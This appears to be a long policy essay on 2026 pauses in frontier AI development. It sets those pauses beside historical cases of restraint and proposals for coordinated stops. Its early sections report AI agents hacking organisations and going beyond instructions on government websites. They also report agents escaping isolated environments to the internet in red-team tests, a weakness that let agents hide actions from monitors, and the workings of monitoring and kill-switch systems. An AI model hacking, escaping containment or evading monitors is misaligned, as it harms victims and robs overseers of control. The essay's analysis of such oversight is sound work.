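OpenAI's first halts were more a reaction to the break-in than an application of its framework. Astra had no part in the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admitted that it had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. It now aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish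 within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it covers. If that work takes up more than about a fifth of OpenAI's compute, a year of monitoring uses more compute than a complete two-week shutdown would leave idle. Routine safeguards could therefore slow a developer more than a publicised pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing needed to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company trying to raise $20 billion, though the delay to its research presumably cost it much more.

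On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations means the company learns less about what its models can do while it continues to train them in other ways.

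### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI later said that it began the September pause because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The press at first linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* dates the decision to a few hours after that disclosure. But OpenAI later said that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September, several days before the disclosure.

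During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. The results suggest that the pause was justified, because the company had been training its most capable models in systems that similar agents could escape.

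It is harder to judge whether 11 days was long enough. OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it both set the condition and decided when it was met. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had carried out at OpenAI earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this.

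OpenAI has since made it easier to carry out a halt. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a system the company introduced in November. Before a model in a research job produces any output, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room. Staff or a separate AI model that monitors the training of frontier models can withdraw permission, and the job then stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system works again.

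This removes most of the technical delay from a halt, but not the time a company needs to test and decide. It works much better for stopping an agent in the middle of a break-in than for stopping a line of machines that design their successors before it reaches the danger threshold.

### Releases held back

On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up the product a few weeks before launch, and it did so because of tests, before any customer had come to harm.

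OpenAI shelved one model but kept selling others and releasing newer ones. In early December, it agreed to widen access to its Astra models through Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the tool will also offer Sol 6.2.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, Amodei writes in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He also writes that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Anthropic had kept releasing models for some months before this, including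 updates to its two most capable lines.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Of the measures the two companies took in 2026, this one is most directly aimed at machines that design their successors, but it is a small step. In the earlier example of a line with a reproduction number of 1.2 and half a year between rounds, growth could not exceed 44 per cent a year. Adding 14 days to each round lowers that limit to 40 per cent. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lower the limit to about 30 per cent. If Anthropic would have spent two weeks testing each model anyway, the 14-day rule may not slow growth at all.

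### How much the companies gave up

The training halts were short compared with the pace of development. If capability doubles every four months, an 11-day halt leaves a developer about 6 per cent below where it would otherwise have been, a two-week halt 8 per cent, and a six-week halt 21 per cent. The true losses were probably smaller, because other research carried on.

Together, though, OpenAI's pauses were less trivial than they look individually. Its two-week and 11-day halts covered 25 of the 72 days, or about a third, between 21 July, when it announced its agents' role in the break-in, and 1 October. The company expects to need more pauses as its models improve. If it keeps halting, repairing its safeguards and starting again, it will in effect be pacing itself rather than stopping.

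Five of the nine halts in the table were responses to something that had already gone wrong. In the other four, OpenAI held back two models because of test results, and Anthropic delayed both its releases and its next training run without an incident forcing it to. But all four came after the July break-in, when the whole industry was under scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the slowing of Astra in August may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly delayed a model because of what it could do in cyberattacks. So companies can act on a warning, although it may have taken a real incident to make them take warnings seriously.

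Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample, but people have questioned whether it was real. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing the company's earlier plans. The evidence that the delay was real comes from Anthropic itself, which says it fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the meantime. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

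Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could in principle find out. Zvi says AI companies have so far given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. Safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by roughly the same amount that autumn, as the commenter who defended Anthropic's position pointed out, so Anthropic could wait six weeks without necessarily losing ground to its closest rival. Waiting while a rival is also delayed is how a developer should behave in a stag hunt, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if OpenAI were racing ahead.

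The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors can accept a delay with a likely end date more easily than a halt without one. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors will not let a developer slow down.

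Google is a less encouraging case. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, it disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. It then released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One of its employees had already spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have delayed some work without announcing it, but it released these models while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

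By early December, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for two months, and Anthropic planned to start pretraining in January. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. He also says American frontier developers are usually no more than a few months apart, so a second delay of the same length could eliminate most of whatever lead Anthropic has.

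## Have rivals given up a dangerous technology before?

The AI companies' pauses of 2026 were short, but governments and scientists have sometimes given up dangerous work for decades. At other times they have continued the work after their original reason for it disappeared.

### The atomic bomb without a German rival

In 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many physicists then joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat was one of them. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he soon doubted his presence was justified, but stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

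Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying. They conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

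Other scientists had joined for the same reason and stayed. When Rotblat asked them why, they most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb worked, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others wanted to put off that debate until Japan was beaten. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

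No other country was close to having a bomb by then, so a race can't fully explain why the work went on. The war with Japan was still killing people, which makes this a harsh test of restraint. But the scientists had also never agreed beforehand that Germany's failure would be a reason to stop, and when their first motive lapsed, others were available. A frontier developer that says it builds dangerous AI only because its rivals do might also find other reasons to continue if those rivals stopped.

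### From the Baruch Plan to the test bans

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then work out the controls.

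Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its few bombs during the transition, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up a bomb programme already under way. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Historians still argue whether either government expected to succeed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

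The rivals had more success when they tried to give up less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history that October. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bombs, recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told the scientists in July of his decision to resume. The Soviet Union therefore kept to the pause for some weeks while preparing to end it. The Americans could not see these preparations clearly, although they could hardly have missed the tests.

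In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because an underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake at a distance, and the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The three have kept to the ban on open-air testing for more than 60 years. France and China didn't sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

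The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop the development of new weapons. The nuclear powers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. They had given up the most visible tests, which were also poisoning their own citizens, and kept a substitute that worked almost as well. AI companies could make a similar bargain by agreeing to hold back public releases while still using their new models internally.

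A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has not come into force because some of the required countries have not ratified it. Even so, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. By then the older nuclear powers had data from many hundreds of tests and could check their designs in other ways, so testing was less useful to them than in 1963.

### A treaty without inspectors

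President Richard Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when his advisers doubted that such weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear bombs. The United States also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, in which each promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The treaty does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

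The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

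Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted. The United States had stopped unilaterally 22 years earlier and kept to it, but he had not believed it. An earlier visit might not have ended the Soviet programme, though, because some officials may have wanted a secret advantage whatever the Americans did.

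The United States still did not restart its offensive programme when it learned of the deception. A state can keep to a unilateral stop even when a rival cheats, if it has other weapons to rely on. This is less encouraging for AI, because a developer that gave up its next generation of systems would have no equivalent to rely on.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to move genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague called to object. Within two years other researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that could make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins,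 and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium, though many scientists disliked it. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, also knows of no violation. In February 1975, about 90 American scientists and 60 from 12 other countries met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should happen next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to keep deferring some experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that only four or five people opposed the statement in the final vote. Two of the opponents, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the original appeal for a moratorium.

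The scientists were partly protecting themselves. On the evening before the vote, lawyers had described how courts and government agencies might step in, which strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach agreement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), an American government agency, also paid for the vast majority of this research and could withhold its grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Privately funded researchers followed the rules too. Even Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who called the dangers imaginary, seems to have followed them. When investigators questioned the researchers in his laboratory, none claimed that he had broken the rules. People will apparently accept some restraint without agreeing about the risk, if the burden is modest.

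The temptation to break the rules grew once the work had resumed. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, became the first to clone a mammal's gene, the rat gene for insulin. The group had used a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. One of the researchers, Axel Ullrich, had apparently misunderstood the rule. But according to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned of the problem on 4 February and did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. The public heard nothing until the end of September. Other scientists then asked how the group had worked so quickly under the strict rules when a Harvard team was taking considerably longer (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977)). Unusual speed can be a sign of cheating, but in this case people recognized it as one only after a journalist had exposed the breach.

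The moratorium also slowed the field less than its name suggests. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, dates its end to the federal rules of 1976 rather than to Asilomar, and so counts two years where Fredrickson counts about six months. During those two years, scientists learned to read DNA roughly ten times as fast and to build artificial genes. Gene splicing advanced extremely quickly once it resumed, and a race to produce human insulin began. A halt to large AI training runs that lets smaller-scale research continue, as Anthropic's did, could also be followed by very rapid progress.

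Fredrickson writes that scientists had forbidden, as possibly dangerous, the experiments that could have told them whether the danger was real. Anyone who writes a condition for resuming AI development will recognise this problem. The scientists got around it by starting with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories, and within a few years they had found little to fear. They relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978. Cook-Deegan doubts that heavier or less flexible rules would have held so well. He compares the moratorium to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps after an accident, which is much easier to accept than a permanent limit on every engine.

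### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, an egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Cook-Deegan found that by 1997 every country that had explicitly considered altering human heredity had restricted it, although none had a reliable way to do it. Germany made it a crime, Britain required a licence that its licensing authority could not grant for this purpose, and the American review committee said it would not consider proposals "at present".

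The CRISPR method made gene editing far easier from 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans but had not raised the alarm in public. He had kept the experiment secret to avoid interference, and the public learned of it too late to prevent it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

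His breach did not start a race. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have healthy children by screening embryos instead, so editing offers them little, and any scientist who copied him could expect disgrace. Similarly, the physician Martin Cline lost his post as head of department and several grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without proper permission. Cook-Deegan thinks the penalty fitted the offence, because Cline probably wanted to improve his reputation and mainly damaged it. A company that breaks an AI agreement for money or market share may care much less about disgrace.

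The limits have also changed. Cook-Deegan warned that broad bans could block a way to spare children from diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own. Britain later made an exception for such treatments, and doctors there reported eight births in 2025. The same year an American company, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If a profitable market develops, it will test a restraint that has so far required giving up very little.

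### How much technology do people forgo?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that technology does not follow an inevitable path. She notes that people pursue hardly any of the machines they could build and often hold back even from valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccine research. Several countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, although these might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Similarly, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. During that time, infections killed hundreds of thousands of people a year in the United States alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than most people think.

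One objection is that most forgone technologies offered little profit or military advantage to those who would have built them. Grace concedes that this may be true of some of the weapons on her list. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to answer the objection by collecting only cases in which someone expected to gain a lot but held back because of harm to others. One is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But no company could collect most of that money, because people would benefit from a cooler climate whether or not they paid for it.

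Nuclear power is a better example because utilities can sell the electricity. Some countries held back, but others kept building, so the world did not give it up. According to a comment in the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, politicians have a harder time winning support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

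Grace has a stronger argument for the extreme case, in which a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers. Such a system would be worthless to them, so they would need no coordination to avoid building it, just as people need none to avoid eating sand. This holds if the makers believe the system would probably destroy them. But the generation just before it would be the most valuable product ever sold, and its makers would have to agree that the next one was too dangerous to build.

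### Which kinds of restraint lasted

| Case | What people gave up | Who could have continued | What they would have gained | Could others see cheating? | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Nothing, apart from Rotblat's work | The United States and Britain | A weapon against Japan, power after the war | There was no agreement to break | It never began |
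| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing | The Soviet Union, later others | Security and great-power status | Only with inspectors on the ground | It never began |
| Test pause, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | The three nuclear powers | Better warheads | Tests yes, preparations hardly | Almost three years |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests above ground | The signatories, France and China | Little that underground tests could not provide | Yes | Over 60 years among the first three signatories |
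| Biological weapons, from 1969 | All such weapons | Any state with good microbiologists | A cheap weapon of doubtful military use | Hardly | Since 1969 in the United States; never in the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Many laboratories | Discoveries, prizes, later patents | Partly, once scientists published | About seven months, then rules |
| Edited embryos | Births of edited children | Many laboratories and clinics | Fame, perhaps a market | Rarely before a birth | Decades, with one known breach |

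People kept to these restraints longest when they had little to gain by breaking them, usually because they had a substitute, such as underground tests or embryo screening. It also helped if violations were easy to see, as with open-air tests, but this was not essential, since hardly anyone edits embryos even though a clinic could do it unnoticed. Treaties mattered less than one might expect. The worst deception in the table happened under a treaty, and the restraint on editing embryos rests mostly on national laws and professional disapproval.

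The table includes no case where rivals stayed away for long from a technology that was highly valuable and easy to hide, and that had no substitute. Seven cases can't prove that this is impossible. Undetected cheating would make the record look better than it is, though it would look worse if it misses technologies that people quietly abandoned early on, since these leave few traces. Still, the cases give little reason to expect competitors to hold back from the most capable AI merely because they promised to.

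### Why machines that build machines are different

A new generation of AI can help to build its successor, whereas a nuclear bomb does not help to design the next one. Cheating on an AI agreement therefore also speeds up further cheating, which makes each month before the others find out more dangerous. Fourteen years passed between the Biological Weapons Convention's entry into force in 1975 and the defection that revealed the size of the Soviet programme. At one generation every six months, 28 generations of AI could be built in that time. Even in the seven months between Berg's appeal and Asilomar, AI capability would more than triple if it doubled every four months.

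Far more money is also at stake in AI. The biologists held back before there was a biotechnology industry, so they gave up mainly time and credit for being first. Once making insulin looked possible, patents followed, and two decades later lawyers were still arguing in court about what the San Francisco group had done. Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar model would work for more recent disputes, which involve economic self-interest and deep moral disagreements. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a similar argument about AI, suggesting that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

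Restraint may be easier for AI companies in two ways. In the cases AI Impacts collects, people held back to protect others, whereas the heads of AI companies would also be protecting themselves. Few companies can build frontier models, and gathering their leaders in one room is easier than reaching every laboratory that can edit an embryo. But Collingridge's dilemma applies fully to these companies. Berg's committee acted when recombinant DNA was new and almost nobody depended on it, while AI companies already have customers and shareholders who expect the next model.

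The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker still because trained AI models are so easy to copy. A country that steals the design of a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years and large factories to produce. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Training a new frontier model is more like making a bomb, because it requires an enormous number of specialised chips in a few places, but a finished model is more like a germ, which anyone with a sample and modest equipment can multiply. A joint stop would therefore be easiest to keep before anyone had trained the dangerous generation, because afterwards every copy would need guarding for as long as the danger lasted.

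## What rules for a joint stop have been proposed?

Competitors can keep an agreement to stop only if they know exactly what they agreed to. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Competitors must also agree on which work stops and which developers have to stop it. Most proposals so far leave some of these five points open.

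### The Coordinated Pausing scheme

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Later that year two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers should stop only when one of them finds a dangerous model. Their scheme has five steps:

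1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
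5. Work resumes once it meets a safety threshold.

A model fails these tests if it succeeds at something dangerous. The developers would then also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly reproduce the danger. They would have to keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves, because they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. That would be a big concession. The programmer Simon Willison notes that even Anthropic, which didn't sign a July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, says it has never advocated a ban on them.

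Alaga and Schuett leave it to others to define the danger threshold. They want it to be high, because a joint halt is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. A joint trigger makes this balance harder because one failure stops every developer. If each of five developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm with each new generation, the chance of a false alarm halting the whole industry would be about 23 per cent each time.

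They also suggest making the condition for resuming stricter than the condition for stopping. This would make a developer less likely to pass by luck. If a dangerous model fails a test 80 per cent of the time, and its developer can make small changes and try again, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the halt and who ends it:

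| Version | Who tests the models | Who lets work resume | What deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Each developer | Public pressure, whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developers together | Penalties in a contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everyone | The auditor | The auditor's access to the models |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | Fines and investigations |

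Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, but also the easiest to ignore. Under a contract, a developer could still carry on and pay the penalty, and one that thought it was months from superintelligence might be willing to pay almost any amount. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They think a single auditor is the best compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept. Eventually they want the law to require pausing, partly because only then would an elected government take part in the decision.

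If the leading developers had adopted OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity as their joint threshold, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical. But they could have argued for weeks over whether Claude or Gemini was similar, because Alaga and Schuett don't define similarity either. And if OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards had been enough to end the halt, everyone could have resumed within four weeks.

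### Competition law

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law, even if their motives are good. European Union law forbids companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and the American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence.

Several ways around the problem have been proposed. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could pass on the news of a failed test so that the companies never contact each other. The companies should also avoid agreeing on prices or output, or retaliating against any developer that stays out of the pause.

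These precautions may keep the companies out of court, but they make a joint stop less likely to hold. In a stag hunt, each developer needs to be confident that the others will hold back, which is hard when the precautions bar them from discussing their plans. The advice against retaliation also removes one of the few penalties that private companies could impose on a rival. A mutual auditor solves part of the problem by telling every developer what the others have found. Governments could solve more of it by granting an exemption, as they have in other industries, or by requiring the pause themselves.

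### Asking for the option to stop

In a June essay, Anthropic asked for developers to have the option to slow down or temporarily stop while society and alignment research caught up, and promised to help build the systems that would make this possible. If those systems existed, Anthropic expected to slow or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported the essay as a call for an industry-wide pause rather than for the option of one.

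Anthropic thought that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic could stop alone immediately, but it argued that this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

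Anthropic did not say what should trigger the pause, what should end it or who should adjudicate, although it had said that any credible pause must settle these points. Its promise to join is also hedged. Still, a conditional promise is a sensible first move in a stag hunt, where each party does best by cooperating if the others do. Anthropic loses little if nobody else joins, and the promise gives each rival some reason to think that Anthropic would match its restraint. But if every developer promises only to follow the others, someone still has to set a date for the pause to start.

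On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the American government to help build ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

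The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the letter. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count from the day of publication, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

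People could sign without agreeing on when to stop or for how long. One signatory at OpenAI, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee promised to fight to make sure nobody pauses forever. They can build the same tools together, but they would probably disagree about what conditions would allow work to resume.

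Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too soft. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at 90 per cent or more. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, he argues, someone would close it immediately. The signatories could reply that they want the tools because nobody yet knows how to stop AI development. Soares's complaint applies more strongly to the letter's lack of a deadline for having those tools ready.

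### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models, as well as build the means to do so. He wrote that progress had accelerated since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar inclinations and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

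Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the faults that researchers need to understand, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
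2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

His plan has no trigger, because he wants the slowdown to begin now, and no condition for resuming training, because he does not want training to halt.

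The second step can't gain much time without the third. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is 12 months, and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers keep their pace. After 24 months the two are level, at a capability the Americans would otherwise have reached in 12, so the slowdown has gained 12 months and used up the lead. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain the same 12 months by then. So if democracies slow down alone, they can gain at most 6 to 12 months before China draws level, and Amodei hopes for a year or two.

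To slow China, Amodei supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could extend the lead over China, but they are an awkward way to begin the third step, which requires China's cooperation.

Several of Amodei's rivals agreed with him at least in part. Pachocki had already written, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Altman endorsed the call. So did Musk, who thought that companies could keep new capabilities from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes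 Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would restrict only the most visible part of the work, as the 1963 nuclear test ban did.

On 30 November Amodei proposed turning his plan into law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a law that would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they would have to admit outside evaluators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous one. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

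Amodei's law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Finally, an agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety.

Under Coordinated Pausing, every company stops when one company's model fails a test, whereas under Amodei's law, each company would stop when it reached the threshold itself. The leader would give up the most, because it would have to wait at the threshold while its rivals caught up.

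Zvi supports much of this, but in his commentary on the November essay he says he doesn't know how to design a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. His answer would be useful because one of his three objections, that authoritarian states might build AI first, applies only if some of those states keep developing it.

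### Who would benefit from the rules?

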